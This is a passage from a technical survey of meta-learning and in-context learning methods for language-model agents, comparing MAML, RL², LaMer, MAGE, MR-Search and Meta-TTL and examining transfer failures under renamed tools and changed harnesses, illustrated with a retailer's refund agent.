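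An average can't rise by more than the largest rise among its parts, so one set of figures must be wrong. If the error is in the main results, the meta-learned agent did no better on new websites than ordinary fine-tuning on all 1,009 tasks (12.42%), even though it had two demonstrations. On new domains, the same correction would lower its score from 19.66% to about 17%.

An easy way to settle the question would be to give the baselines the same two demonstrations and tune the learning rate for each model. The test would also need newer models, because CogAgent dates from 2023 and the best agent in the main comparison solved fewer than 25% of the tasks. Late-2026 models perform much better from the start and learn far more from their context, so meta-learned weights could add less.

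### Ordinary pre-training as a rival

Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, ran the missing comparison outside language models. Abbeel had also co-authored the original MAML paper. They trained small agents with RL in three settings and then moved them to tasks outside the training set:

- Coinrun, a platform game from the Procgen benchmark, with up to 10,000 training levels and 20 new ones
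- RLBench, a simulated robot arm, with ten training tasks and one new task at a time
- Atari, with up to ten training games and five new ones

The ordinary method trained one agent on all the tasks together and then fine-tuned it on the new task. The comparison also included Reptile, PEARL and RL². Reptile, which is closely related to FOMAML, takes several update steps on one task and then moves the starting weights part of the way towards the result. PEARL and RL² adapt without updating the agent's weights.

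Ordinary pre-training followed by fine-tuning performed as well as or better than the meta-learning methods. It beat Reptile on Coinrun and matched it on the robot tasks. On Atari, no form of pre-training reliably beat training from scratch, probably because the games have too little in common. Mandi and colleagues note that the ordinary method was simpler and took less compute, and they recommend it as a standard baseline.

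They also offer a reason why earlier studies had favoured meta-learning. Those studies tested variations of one task, such as making a simulated robot run forwards or backwards. The robot's surroundings look the same in both cases, so the agent has to work out from experience what it should do. In the 2022 experiments, the agent could tell the tasks apart from one look at the screen, so knowing how to identify the task gave it no advantage.

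By this distinction, the retailer has both kinds of problem. Learning an unfamiliar ticket system is a new task, and the 2022 results favour ordinary pre-training for it. Learning whether closing a ticket cancels a refund is a variation, since the screen looks the same under either rule, and meta-learning has a better chance of helping here. Mandi and colleagues acknowledge that their study had too few training tasks on the robot and Atari benchmarks to rule out that meta-learning would do better with more. Its agents were also small networks that learned from pixels, so the results apply only loosely to language models. The Kimi-Dev experiments are closer to language-model agents and support the same conclusion, since staged training with no outer loop also produced a model that adapted far faster than its base model.

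### Newer gradient-based methods

None of the newer methods below has been tested on agents that work in software, but they show what the approach can achieve elsewhere.

The clearest evidence that the starting weights matter comes from Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*. Their model keeps training on a long text while reading it, so its weights store what it has read. In a small demonstration, they removed the model's attention layers, so it could remember earlier words only through these updates. The updates barely improved its predictions when it started from ordinary weights, but with meta-learned starting weights it did almost as well as a model with full attention. The two versions without attention received the same text and made the same kind of update, a control that the web-agent study lacks.

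The full-size version, with 3 billion parameters, improved with longer texts in the same way as an ordinary model, but it recalled exact details poorly. It retrieved a pass-key hidden in a text of 128,000 tokens 6% of the time, against 99% for full attention. A refund rule that appears once in a clerk's recording is the same sort of detail, so a firm that stores demonstrations in the weights should check whether the model can recall such details.

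*Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies MAML to language models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The inner loop trains a LoRA add-on on eight attempts at a problem by various models, and the outer loop rewards a correct solution afterwards. When all eight attempts were wrong, the adapted models still solved more maths and science problems than models that read the same attempts in their prompts, even though they had trained only on maths. However, they scored 4.5 to 4.9 points lower than the same base models thinking at length without any attempts to learn from. They outscored those base models, by 7 to 10 points, only when some of the attempts were correct. An agent that fails its first twenty tickets would have only wrong attempts to learn from.

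Singla, Natarajan and Diddigi (2026), in *From Trajectories to Instructions*, replace the inner gradient step altogether. Their method, LA-MAML, feeds the task's written instruction into a small network, which computes a change to the weights:

$$\theta_{\text{task}} = \theta + \delta\, f_\phi(\text{instruction})$$

The outer loop trains the starting weights $\theta$ and the network $f_\phi$ together, with step size $\delta$. The agent then adapts to a new task without attempting it first. The tests used BabyAI, a set of grid worlds in which a simple agent follows instructions such as going to a particular object or opening a door. LA-MAML needed fewer steps on average than MAML in all seven environments, though the difference was negligible in some, such as GoToLocal (43.6 steps against 44.2). Each training iteration also took 28% to 60% less time.

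Singla and colleagues point out that BabyAI's instructions follow templates and reliably name the goal. Office requests are often vaguer, and this method can pass on only what the instruction contains. For example, "Refund the duplicate charge" doesn't include the requirement to leave the ticket open.

*Adaptive Constraint Propagation* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) presents MetaJuLS, a small network that helps a language model produce text in a strict format such as JSON. A program checks each new token against a set of rules, and MetaJuLS decides which rule to check next. The connection to agents is loose, since the language model itself never changes. After meta-training with MAML on parsing and formatting tasks, MetaJuLS adapted to a new language or format in 5 to 10 gradient steps (5 to 15 seconds) and reached 85% to 94% of the performance of a network trained for that task alone.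 The comparison leaves out an ordinarily pre-trained network given the same few steps, so it doesn't show how much MAML contributed. Meta-training took 120 GPU-hours, even though the network is far smaller than a language model.

### Why the method is costly for large models

The matrix $H_i$ has one entry for every pair of weights. For an 18-billion-parameter model that would be more than $10^{20}$ numbers, so software never writes the matrix out and instead computes its product with the gradient directly. This takes an extra backward pass through the model, and the intermediate results of the inner step have to stay in memory until the outer step is finished. Each further inner step adds another set of results. Training once on an average agent trajectory of 39,000 tokens already takes a lot of memory.

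*GradMem* (2026), on language models that write their context into a small memory by gradient descent, reports that more inner steps can also make training less stable because each step deepens the calculation. Tandon and colleagues update only some layers in the last quarter of the model, partly because updating the attention layers in the inner loop made the outer loop unstable.

LoRA reduces the number of weights that change, but it solves only part of the problem because gradients still have to pass through the frozen layers. Wu and colleagues trained only LoRA add-ons for models less than a quarter of CogAgent's size, and still had to cut short the chain of inner steps to save memory.

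FOMAML needs little more than ordinary fine-tuning does, apart from a copy of the trainable weights to return to after each task. Verma and colleagues ran it on eight modest graphics cards. Gathering the data is still difficult, because meta-learning needs many separate tasks. Wu and colleagues found no suitable collection, so they built one with 12,810 problems and more than 63,000 groups of attempts.

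If the inner step is an RL update, the agent needs new attempts to compute the update and more afterward to score the result. Finn and colleagues mostly used 20 attempts per update for their simulated robots. With 20 attempts before the update and 20 after, one pass over 100 office tasks would take 4,000 attempts, or about 156 million tokens at the average length of NVIDIA's trajectories. Each task would also need its own practice environment and grader. The resulting weights work only with one base model, so a developer who switches to a newer one has to repeat the meta-training.

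## Training agents to learn across attempts without weight updates

With MAML, an agent stores what it learns about a new task in its weights, so every new task requires gradient steps. The methods in this section instead meta-train a model once, freeze it, and keep everything it learns afterwards in its context. The frozen weights then act as a learning algorithm, because they determine what the agent tries next given the record of its earlier attempts. A refund agent trained this way would see in the ledger that a refund never went out, suspect that closing the ticket was the cause, and leave the next ticket open.

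Language models can already learn across attempts to some extent when a harness shows them notes or reflections from earlier runs. The methods below train this ability.

### Learning in a network's memory

An early version for small networks came from Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*. Their agent is a recurrent network, which passes a vector of numbers called the hidden state from each step to the next. During training the network plays $K$ episodes of one task in a row and keeps its hidden state between them. An ordinary RL algorithm then updates the weights to increase the total reward

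$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k\Big]$$

where $R_k$ is the reward from episode $k$. As Hoppmann and Scholz describe it, the weights learn slowly, over many tasks, while the hidden state adapts quickly within the $K$ episodes of one task.

Training the network to maximize reward summed over episodes encourages it to explore. If it gives up reward in one episode to find the goal, and can then reach the goal in all the remaining ones, its total reward is higher. Training on the reward of single episodes provides no incentive to sacrifice one episode for later ones.

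### Copying a learner, or copying the right answer

Two later methods train on recorded data with a supervised loss, so they need no RL across episodes. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced algorithm distillation in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*. They run an ordinary RL algorithm separately on many tasks and save each learning history, from the first aimless episodes to the last good ones. They then train a transformer to predict each action from the history before it. The loss is the same as for SFT, except that $h_t$ now includes earlier episodes. Because the recorded agent keeps improving, the transformer has to reproduce that improvement to predict the later actions accurately.

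In one test, the agent had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door in a dark room of 9 by 9 cells, which allows 6,561 different tasks. After training on 2,000 histories, the transformer learned tasks it had mostly not seen before almost perfectly from its own attempts, with its weights fixed. A control transformer trained only on expert episodes failed to learn in most of the environments. A firm that trains only on flawless recordings may have the same problem, because a clerk who already knows the rule about closing tickets never shows how to discover it.

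The transformer learned near-optimally only when its context covered at least two to four episodes. At NVIDIA's average of 39,000 tokens per agent run, that would be 78,000 to 156,000 tokens. Laskin and colleagues name long episodes as the method's main limitation. The method also needs the complete history of an RL algorithm mastering each training task, which takes far more than twenty attempts per task.

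*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduces the decision-pretrained transformer. Each training example contains a record of interactions with a task, a situation from that task, and the best action in that situation. The recorded actions can be poor because the model learns to predict the best action rather than the recorded agent's next one. In one test with unseen goals, the model earned a reward of 61.5 when given records of random wandering that had an average reward of 1.1.

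Suppose a developer builds 100 practice ticket systems, and in 30 of them closing a ticket cancels a pending refund. The developer knows each system's rule, so they can label the right action. With an empty record, the trained model should leave the ticket open 30% of the time, because that is how often this was right in training. After one ledger entry that shows a cancelled refund, it should leave tickets open nearly always. This is called posterior sampling. The agent picks a guess about the task with probability equal to how likely it is given the evidence, then acts on it.

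### What the proofs cover

Lee and colleagues prove that their model behaves exactly like posterior sampling under several assumptions. The model must match its training distribution perfectly, and training must follow a slightly modified procedure that also gives the model its recent states and actions. The actions in each record must depend only on what that record contains. A clerk's demonstration breaks this last condition because the clerk follows a rule that is not in the recording.

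The proof comes with a limit on regret, the total reward the agent loses compared with a perfect one. Over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, in a task with $S$ possible states and $A$ actions, regret grows no faster than

$$C\,H^{3/2}\,S\,\sqrt{AK}$$

apart from logarithmic factors, so the limit on the average loss per episode shrinks as $1/\sqrt{K}$. For transfer the important term is $C$, the largest ratio between a task's frequency in the test and its frequency in training. If the retailer's rule never occurs in the training tasks, $C$ is infinite and the guarantee disappears.

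Lin, Bai and Mei (2024), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, analyse both methods with a finite number $n$ of training histories. For algorithm distillation, they show that the gap in total reward over $T$ steps between the transformer and the algorithm it copies is at most on the order of

$$T^2\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal{N}\,T/\delta)}{n}}+\sqrt{\varepsilon}\right)$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ measures the size of the model class, $\varepsilon$ is how far the best model in that class falls short of the algorithm, and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. If the model class stays fixed and $\varepsilon$ is negligible, doubling the number of steps takes about sixteen times as many histories for the same guarantee. The gap is also relative to the source algorithm, so more data cannot make up for copying a bad one. For the decision-pretrained transformer, the recorded behaviour can be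 bad. The price is an extra factor that grows as the records become less like those that posterior sampling would produce.

Lin and colleagues also prove that transformers can carry out several near-optimal learning algorithms in context. Their examples are small formal problems with few states or actions. None of these theorems covers a language model that reads error messages and makes thirty tool calls, so the evidence for agents must come from experiments.

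### LaMer and the return across attempts

In December 2025 Jiang and colleagues applied the idea behind RL² to language-model agents, with the prompt in place of the hidden state. Their method, LaMer, trains on trials of up to three attempts at one task:

1. The agent attempts the task. If it succeeds, the trial ends.
2. If it fails, the harness tells it so and asks it to work out its mistakes and write a better plan.
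3. The environment returns to the same starting state, and the agent tries again with the earlier record and the plan in its prompt.

Unlike ordinary RL, LaMer credits an attempt with its own reward plus a share of the rewards of later ones. Leaving out the smaller discount within an attempt, the return for attempt $n$ is

$$G_n = R_n + \sum_{m>n} \gamma^{\,m-n} R_m$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount between attempts. With $\gamma = 0.6$, a success on the third attempt credits the second with 0.6 of the reward and the first with $0.6^2 = 0.36$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first attempt gets 0.81. The update therefore reinforces a failed first attempt if a success followed. It trains the written reflection too, using the reward of the attempt that comes after it.

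The discount decides how much exploration is worth. Take two invented agents. The cautious one succeeds on 40% of attempts and learns nothing from failure. The probing one spends its first attempt gathering information, so it succeeds only 10% of the time at first but 70% of the time on each later attempt. These are the expected returns from the first attempt onwards, counting a success as 1:

| Discount | Cautious agent | Probing agent |
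|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary RL) | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.82 |

Training favours the probing agent only if the discount is above about 0.71. Within three attempts, though, the probing agent solves 92% of tasks and the cautious one 78%, so a high discount suits a developer who cares only about eventual success. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, the best discount was 0.6 for Webshop and for Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, but 0.9 for MineSweeper, where the player has to find hidden mines.

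### LaMer's results

The main experiments used Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. The strongest baseline was GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also compares different actions taken from the same state. Both methods used 24 attempts per task for each update. GiGPO made 24 independent attempts, while LaMer ran eight trials of three attempts each. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on the first attempt and within three attempts.

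| Environment | GiGPO, first attempt | LaMer, first attempt | GiGPO, within three | GiGPO with memory, within three | LaMer, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 42.4 | 44.1 | 47.9 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0 | 44.1 | 55.1 | 60.4 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | 73.4 | 67.8 | 75.2 | 74.0 | 89.1 |

The GiGPO agent gained only 2 to 3 points from two more attempts, while the LaMer agent gained 14 to 30, partly because RL had made the GiGPO agent repeat itself. When Jiang and colleagues sampled several runs per task, the LaMer agent's runs varied more than the GiGPO agent's.

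In the column with memory, the RL-trained agent gets the same reflections and records between attempts as LaMer, a control that the web-agent study of MAML lacked. The memory helps the RL-trained agent on two environments and slightly hurts it on the third. LaMer still leads by 8, 14 and 15 points, so most of its advantage comes from training on sequences of attempts.

On the first attempt, LaMer scored 8 points below GiGPO on MineSweeper and 6 points below it on Webshop, as one would expect from an agent that had learned to use that attempt to gather information. For a retailer whose agent gets one attempt per ticket, these results favor the ordinary RL agent. But when the team repeated the experiment on Sokoban and MineSweeper with Llama-3.1-8B, LaMer led from the first attempt. It solved 20.3% of Sokoban puzzles within three attempts, compared with 6.3% for the ordinary RL agent.

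Jiang and colleagues tested transfer on ALFWorld's household tasks by training agents to pick up, examine, clean and heat objects, and holding out two other kinds of task. LaMer solved 81.0% of the tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 58.1% for the RL agent, and 50.2% of those that involved placing two objects, compared with 36.0%. Cooling something in a fridge is much like heating it in a microwave, so this is transfer between similar tasks in one simulated house. LaMer also outperformed the RL agent on Sokoban boards with more boxes and MineSweeper boards with more mines.

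In another experiment the team varied what the agent carried from one attempt to the next:

| Environment | Full record alone | Reflection alone | Both (default) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 34.8 | 56.4 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 69.5 | 80.5 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | 89.3 | 92.8 | 89.1 |

Reflections alone did best in every test, though by only half a point on Sokoban. This helps in real software work, where three full records would take more than 100,000 tokens and three reflections perhaps a few thousand.

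LaMer took about twice as long to train as ordinary RL with the same number of attempts. Each LaMer attempt has to wait for the one before it, whereas independent attempts can run at the same time.

### Rewarding improvement: MAGE

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, keep the three attempts and the reflections but reward each attempt for its improvement on the one before. Without a discount, the three rewards add up to

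$$R_1 + (R_2 - R_1) + (R_3 - R_2) = R_3$$

so only the last attempt counts, and the agent loses nothing by failing the first two. In practice MAGE applies a discount of 0.6 between attempts, which leaves the first attempt some weight of its own. The method also covers games against opponents, where the agent plays several rounds against one opponent and has to work out its habits. Training compares the agent's results only with others against the same kind of opponent. Mixing opponents in these comparisons lowered success at noughts and crosses from 67.2% to 54.7%.

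With Qwen3-4B again, the success rates in per cent after the last attempt were:

| Environment | GiGPO | LaMer, as rerun for MAGE | MAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 71.9 | 68.8 | 77.3 |
| Webshop | 79.7 | 70.3 | 100.0 |
| ALFWorld | 88.3 | 89.8 | 91.4 |
| Noughts and crosses | 41.4 | 60.2 | 67.2 |
| Kuhn poker (three cards) | 65.6 | 59.4 | 65.6 |

The poker row provides no evidence about learning, because the untrained model already scored 64.8% and the highest possible score was 65.6%. All the scores are multiples of 1/128, which suggests 128 test runs per cell and a standard error of about 4 points for most cells. MAGE's leads over GiGPO on ALFWorld and Sokoban are therefore within noise, but its lead on Webshop is larger than that, although MAGE reached that score on its fifth attempt and LaMer's own tests used only three.

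In the rerun shown in the middle column, LaMer scored below GiGPO on Sokoban and Webshop, the reverse of the original paper's results. Yang and colleagues also tried LaMer's kind of return in their own system and saw a change of only about 0.8 points on Webshop, where Jiang and colleagues had reported a rise of 21 points between the first attempt and the third. Both teams used the same model, but Yang and colleagues let it reason at length before acting, while Jiang and colleagues turned that mode off. This probably helps explain why GiGPO solved so many more Sokoban puzzles in Yang and colleagues' runs. A model that already reasons well may have less to gain from a second attempt, or one of the implementations may have a flaw. The size of LaMer's advantage will remain uncertain until a third team runs both methods.

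### Reflecting without a success signal: MR-Search

The refund agent usually isn't told whether it has succeeded, and neither is a search agent. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search*, Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) train an agent, MR-Search, for this situation. It answers a question by searching Wikipedia, reflects, searches again and gives a possibly revised answer. During training, a program compares every answer with the correct one. In use, the agent gets no such feedback, so it must also recognise when its first answer was right and keep it.

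The program assigns credit much as LaMer does, but without a discount. It compares each agent's second answer, for example, with the second answers of other runs on the same question, then adds the advantages of later answers to those of earlier ones.

MR-Search with three answers per question averaged 41.4% accuracy across seven question-answering benchmarks with a 3-billion-parameter model and 46.0% with a 7-billion-parameter model. Search-R1, which trains with ordinary RL on single answers, averaged 34.7% and 42.1%. Another comparison in the paper puts the larger Search-R1 model at 43.5%, so MR-Search's lead at that size is between 2.5 and 3.9 points. When Xiao and colleagues removed the credit that earlier answers get for later ones, the 7-billion model fell to 43.8%, so that credit accounts for 2.2 points of the 2.5-point lead over the stronger baseline figure. Giving Search-R1 the same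 reflection prompts at test time barely helped.

Xiao and colleagues also tried leaving the first two answers unrewarded, which is close to MAGE's approach. This raised accuracy from 41.3% to 43.2% on ASearcher, a benchmark that needs long searches, but lowered it on all seven other benchmarks. These results suggest that free exploration helps only when the task is hard enough to need it. They tested only one search tool and no frontier models, and list both as limitations.

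### Learning the rule for updating the agent: Meta-TTL

All the methods so far train the weights of the model that acts, so a firm that rents its model cannot use them. *META-TTL* (Lou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead trains only a piece of text, called a "meta-prompt". TTL stands for test-time learning. One frozen model, the actor, does the task. After each attempt, a second frozen model reads the record of all attempts so far and rewrites the actor's instructions. The meta-prompt tells this second model how to diagnose failures and what advice to give.

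The inner loop is a session of three attempts (six for text games) with the actor's instructions rewritten in between. The outer loop improves the meta-prompt:

1. Run a session on a training task with the current meta-prompt.
2. Have a language model extract the facts specific to that task, so that it can separate them from faults in the way the second model gave advice. It then proposes a new meta-prompt that corrects those faults.
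3. Run sessions on validation tasks with the new meta-prompt, and keep it if its average improvement over the current one is positive. The program first rescales each task's scores by their past spread, so that tasks with large swings don't dominate.

The score for a session weights attempt $k$ by $k$:

$$\frac{\sum_k k\,R_k}{\sum_k k\,R_{\max}}$$

Over three attempts, an agent that fails twice and then succeeds scores 0.50, and one that succeeds first and then fails twice scores 0.17. LaMer's discount instead makes an early success worth more than a late one.

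Lou and colleagues tested the method on more realistic software than the LaMer and MAGE teams did, and with larger models. Gemini-3-Flash was the actor, and GPT-5 rewrote its instructions. The tests used WebArena-Lite, which consists of tasks on working websites, and τ²-bench, which simulates customer service with tools and company policies. The table gives the weighted scores.

| Test tasks | Actor alone | Untrained meta-prompt | Best competing method | Meta-TTL |
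|---|---|---|---|---|
| Websites used in meta-training, new tasks | 0.563 | 0.567 | 0.619 | 0.693 |
| New websites | 0.694 | 0.722 | 0.728 | 0.766 |
| Airline service, new tasks | 0.450 | 0.633 | 0.650 | 0.717 |
| Retail service, new tasks | 0.425 | 0.558 | 0.633 | 0.700 |
| Telecom service, a new domain | 0.272 | 0.433 | 0.525 | 0.583 |

The comparison with the untrained meta-prompt isolates the effect of meta-learning, because the two set-ups are otherwise the same. Meta-learning accounts for almost the whole gain on familiar websites. It adds about 0.04 on new websites and 0.15 on telecom. However, the lead on new websites could be noise because the tests are small. The average success rates for the individual sites are consistent with about 30 test tasks on the familiar websites and 44 on the new ones, with three runs each.

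The learned meta-prompts are readable, and some of their advice addresses problems with untrained note-taking. One instructs the second model to keep a finding together with the conditions under which it worked, which notes tend to lose as an agent revises them. Another distinguishes failures where the actor ignored good advice from failures where the advice was wrong.

Meta-training cost $30 to $70 per benchmark in model fees, for 205 to 350 sessions, and needed no GPUs. On text games, with a small model giving the advice, training the meta-prompt took 350 rollouts and led to a score of 0.232 on new games. Training the same model's weights with GRPO took 1,920 rollouts and led to a score of 0.174, barely above the untrained model's 0.168. GEPA, the prompt optimiser, scored 0.198. Its prompts contained more facts specific to the training games, which don't help in other games.

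Using Qwen3-8B as the actor, Lou and colleagues compared Meta-TTL, which adapts through the prompt, with SFT from MAML-trained starting weights. Across three new text games, the actor alone scored 0.094, SFT with MAML 0.157 and Meta-TTL 0.201. But the MAML version did much better than Meta-TTL on one game (0.405 against 0.238) and scored zero on another. Meta-TTL also used a second copy of the model and a meta-prompt developed with stronger models, so the result favours adapting through the prompt but doesn't settle whether it is better than MAML.

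### What the experiments take for granted

LaMer, MAGE and Meta-TTL all return the agent to the same starting state between attempts. In MineSweeper the mines stay where they were, so part of what the agent learns from a failed attempt is the answer to that particular board. The retailer's agent will rarely see the same ticket twice, so it needs to learn things from one ticket that help with other tickets in the same system. None of the three methods rewards this directly. A developer training a refund agent could reward it by putting several different tickets from one company in each trial and changing the company, along with its rules, between trials.

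Retries also have to be harmless, so the first two attempts have to take place in a practice copy.

**The environment must stay the same long enough to be worth learning.** In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to choose among three options with unknown pay-offs, which were redrawn after a random number of rounds. On a scale where 0 is random choice and 1 is perfect knowledge, the agent scored 0.70 when the pay-offs lasted 30 rounds on average and 0.04 when they lasted one round. Cutting its memory from 1,024 tokens to 32 also lowered the score to about zero. In a gridworld with longer episodes, cutting memory to 256 tokens was enough to lower the score from 0.67 to 0.12.

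Credit across episodes, the central idea in LaMer, had a less consistent effect. Removing it made no appreciable difference in the three-option task but lowered the gridworld score from 0.67 to 0.41. Rentschler and Roberts think the model was behaving somewhat like posterior sampling, which explores by acting on uncertain guesses even when exploration isn't rewarded. If they are right, cross-episode credit helps most when useful information takes many deliberate steps to get, as it does in ticket systems, which are more like the gridworld than the three-option task.

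The retailer's rules stay the same for months, so its environment easily meets this condition. The harness still has to carry the lessons from one ticket to the next.

**The agent receives a signal when it fails.** In LaMer's trials, the harness signals each failure and stops once the agent succeeds. In the refund run, nothing on the screen showed the failure, so the agent would have reflected as if it had succeeded. Of these methods, only MR-Search is designed to work without such feedback, and it still needed correct answers throughout training. The practice tickets therefore need a ledger check that runs before the agent reflects.

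**Training and test tasks come from one family.** Meta-TTL tests a change of domain most strongly. Its lead over the best competing method fell from 12% on familiar websites to 5% on new ones, but stayed at about 11% when the tasks changed from airline and retail service to telecom. The infinite $C$ in the proof for the decision-pretrained transformer is the extreme case of a mismatch between training and test tasks.

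LaMer, MAGE and MR-Search trained small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on short tasks. MAGE limited ALFWorld runs to 10 turns and prompts to about 4,000 tokens, a tenth of the length of an average agent run in NVIDIA's corpus. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model solved at most 13% of the tasks in any of LaMer's three main environments within three attempts, so it had a lot to learn. Late-2026 frontier models already learn unfamiliar puzzle games from their own actions, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores show, so training across attempts might only give small models a skill that large ones have. Meta-TTL is some evidence against that, since GPT-5 gave better advice with a learned meta-prompt than with an untrained one. But both of Meta-TTL's models are well behind the late-2026 frontier. For a firm that rents its model, the most useful next experiment would be to repeat the comparison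 with a current model on sequences of different tickets.

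## Where transfer fails: changed interfaces, changed environments and lost abilities

An adapted agent can pass the retailer's test and still fail a month later. A software update might rename an action or change how the system responds, and the refund training might have weakened the agent's other skills. The success rate on refund tickets doesn't measure these problems, so each needs its own test.

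### The agent keeps using the old commands

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, asked whether fine-tuning on trajectories teaches an agent what its tools do or only which strings of text used to work. Their test, PIPE, changes only the names of the agent's actions. In an online shop, for example, "click" becomes "press", but the written description of the action stays the same. Each environment has one renamed version that uses synonyms and another that uses meaningless symbols. An agent that understands its tools should be able to read the descriptions and use the renamed actions.

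The test covered 16 environments from two benchmarks, AgentBench and AgentGym. The worst results came from AgentLM, a family of Llama 2 models that another team fine-tuned on AgentBench trajectories. On WebShop, the 14-billion-parameter version scored 61.2 with the original names and 4.4 and 3.1 with the two sets of new ones. The 7- and 70-billion versions also fell from above 50 to below 3. GPT-3.5 scored higher with the new names (56.4 and 50.5, up from 46.0). But GPT-5-mini fell from 36.2 to 1.3 with one set of new names, so the new names may have made WebShop harder for some models regardless of their training.

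Gu and colleagues also fine-tuned newer models on AgentGym trajectories and tested them before and after. These are the scores out of 100 for Qwen3-14B, with the two renamed versions averaged:

| Environment | Original names, before | Original names, after | New names, before | New names, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 9.6 | 88.9 | 9.6 | 82.9 |
| ScienceWorld | 54.6 | 81.2 | 50.8 | 60.0 |
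| ALFWorld | 50.5 | 55.0 | 47.0 | 40.0 |

On WebShop, more than 90% of the gain from fine-tuning carried over to the new names. On ScienceWorld, only about a third did, and on ALFWorld the small gain became a loss. An ordinary evaluation would have shown an improvement in all three.

In failed runs in the shop, the fine-tuned agent kept writing "click" although the environment had listed "find" and "press" as the only valid actions. In ALFWorld, it kept trying "go to" after repeated error messages, although the command had changed to "navigate to". Untrained agents almost never did this.

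Gu and colleagues also tried to measure the habit directly. They gave the agent both names for every action, with identical effects, and counted which it used. With $n^{\text{old}}_k$ and $n^{\text{new}}_k$ for the number of calls under each name on task $k$ of $K$, they define interface reliance as

$$\text{IR} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\frac{n^{\text{old}}_k+1}{n^{\text{new}}_k+1}\right)$$

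An agent that uses the old name nine times and the new one once on every task scores 10/2 = 5, and an agent with no preference scores 1. Everything was run twice, with the order of the names swapped, in case agents prefer whichever name comes first.

On this measure, the 70-billion-parameter AgentLM model scored 9.9 on ALFWorld and 0.9 on WebShop. Yet renaming lowered its task score on ALFWorld only from 50 to 45 and 35, while its task score on WebShop fell from 50.2 to 2.3 and 0. The measure therefore did not detect the worst failure. An agent can use both names when both are available and still fail when the familiar one is removed, and the formula also gives 1 for an agent that calls neither. The renaming test is the better check for a firm. It takes one extra copy of the harness with different tool names, and the firm also has to run it on the unadapted model to see whether the new names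 are harder in themselves.

The test also helps developers decide when to stop training, because those who look only at the score with the original names may keep the most brittle version. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B for eight passes over the AgentBench data. On the database tasks, the early passes raised the score with the original names and lowered it with the new ones, and later passes closed much of the gap. The recovery was weaker on operating-system tasks, and on ScienceWorld the score with new names stayed lower throughout.

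There is less evidence on how to prevent these losses. Agent-FLAN, a model whose training data separates the output format from the reasoning, often lost less than AgentLM, but its WebShop score still fell from 46.1 to 13.6 and 0. Gu and colleagues did not isolate the cause. They suggest, but did not test, splitting trajectories that use many tools into simpler ones that each use a single tool. An easier option for a firm that controls its own harness is to make it accept both the old and the new names.

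### Scores fall in a different harness

A new harness changes the instructions, tool definitions and action format at once. Singhal and colleagues at NVIDIA tested Lightning on SWE-bench Verified in six harnesses, after 100 billion tokens of mid-training and identical full SFT. The numbers are percentages of tasks solved.

| Harness | No mid-training | Mid-training without agent trajectories | Full mixture | Total gain |
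|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 59.7 | 60.5 | 63.5 | 3.8 |
| OpenCode | 52.0 | 50.1 | 63.1 | 11.1 |
| Claude Code | 46.0 | 50.7 | 60.9 | 14.9 |
| Pi | 45.7 | 48.8 | 59.9 | 14.2 |
| Hermes | 43.3 | 43.3 | 50.0 | 6.7 |
| Codex | 42.1 | 45.9 | 61.1 | 19.0 |
| Average | 48.1 | 49.9 | 59.8 | 11.6 |

Mid-training on the full mixture improved Lightning only slightly in OpenHands, the harness for the team's main SWE-bench evaluations and the one in which it already performed best. The gains in the other five harnesses were much larger. Without mid-training, Lightning's average solve rate in those five was 13.9 points lower than in OpenHands. With the full mixture, the difference was 4.5 points.

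The same pattern is clearer in the larger model, Super. After 65 billion tokens of mid-training and short SFT, its score rose by 0.6 points in OpenHands, which is within noise, but by an average of 8.6 points in the other five harnesses and by 6.8 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Testing only in OpenHands would have missed these gains.

Agent trajectories clearly matter, since mid-training without them added only 1.8 points on average. The trajectories came from more than ten harnesses, and this variety is a plausible cause of the gain because the Qwen team found that trajectories from one harness transfer poorly to another. But Singhal and colleagues never trained on the same number of trajectories from a single harness, and they say that their results cannot separate the effect of variety from the effect of having trajectories at all.

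A firm with one harness can take the opposite approach and match the training format to it. *ZGCM-1* (2026), the report on an open 7-billion-parameter model from the Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing, describes matching the system instructions, tool definitions and layout of tool outputs in the fine-tuning data to those the agent would meet in use. Mismatches substantially lowered the agent's performance. Matching is easy when the firm generates its own trajectories, but the agent may perform worse if the firm later switches harness. The firm should rerun its whole test before making such a switch.

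### The usual strategy stops working

The names of the actions can stay the same while the system behaves differently. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, studied this in command-line tasks. A run that succeeds usually depends on things the instructions never mention, such as being able to write files in a certain folder. Their pipeline, AGNI, finds one of these assumptions and breaks it while keeping the instructions and the grader the same:

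1. GPT-5.5 attempts the original task several times, and a model lists what the successful runs took for granted.
2. A model proposes changes that would break one of those assumptions. They can affect what the agent sees, what it can do, what it has permission to do or how the software responds.
3. A model builds the altered environment and writes a new solution. AGNI keeps the task only if the new solution passes and the original one fails.
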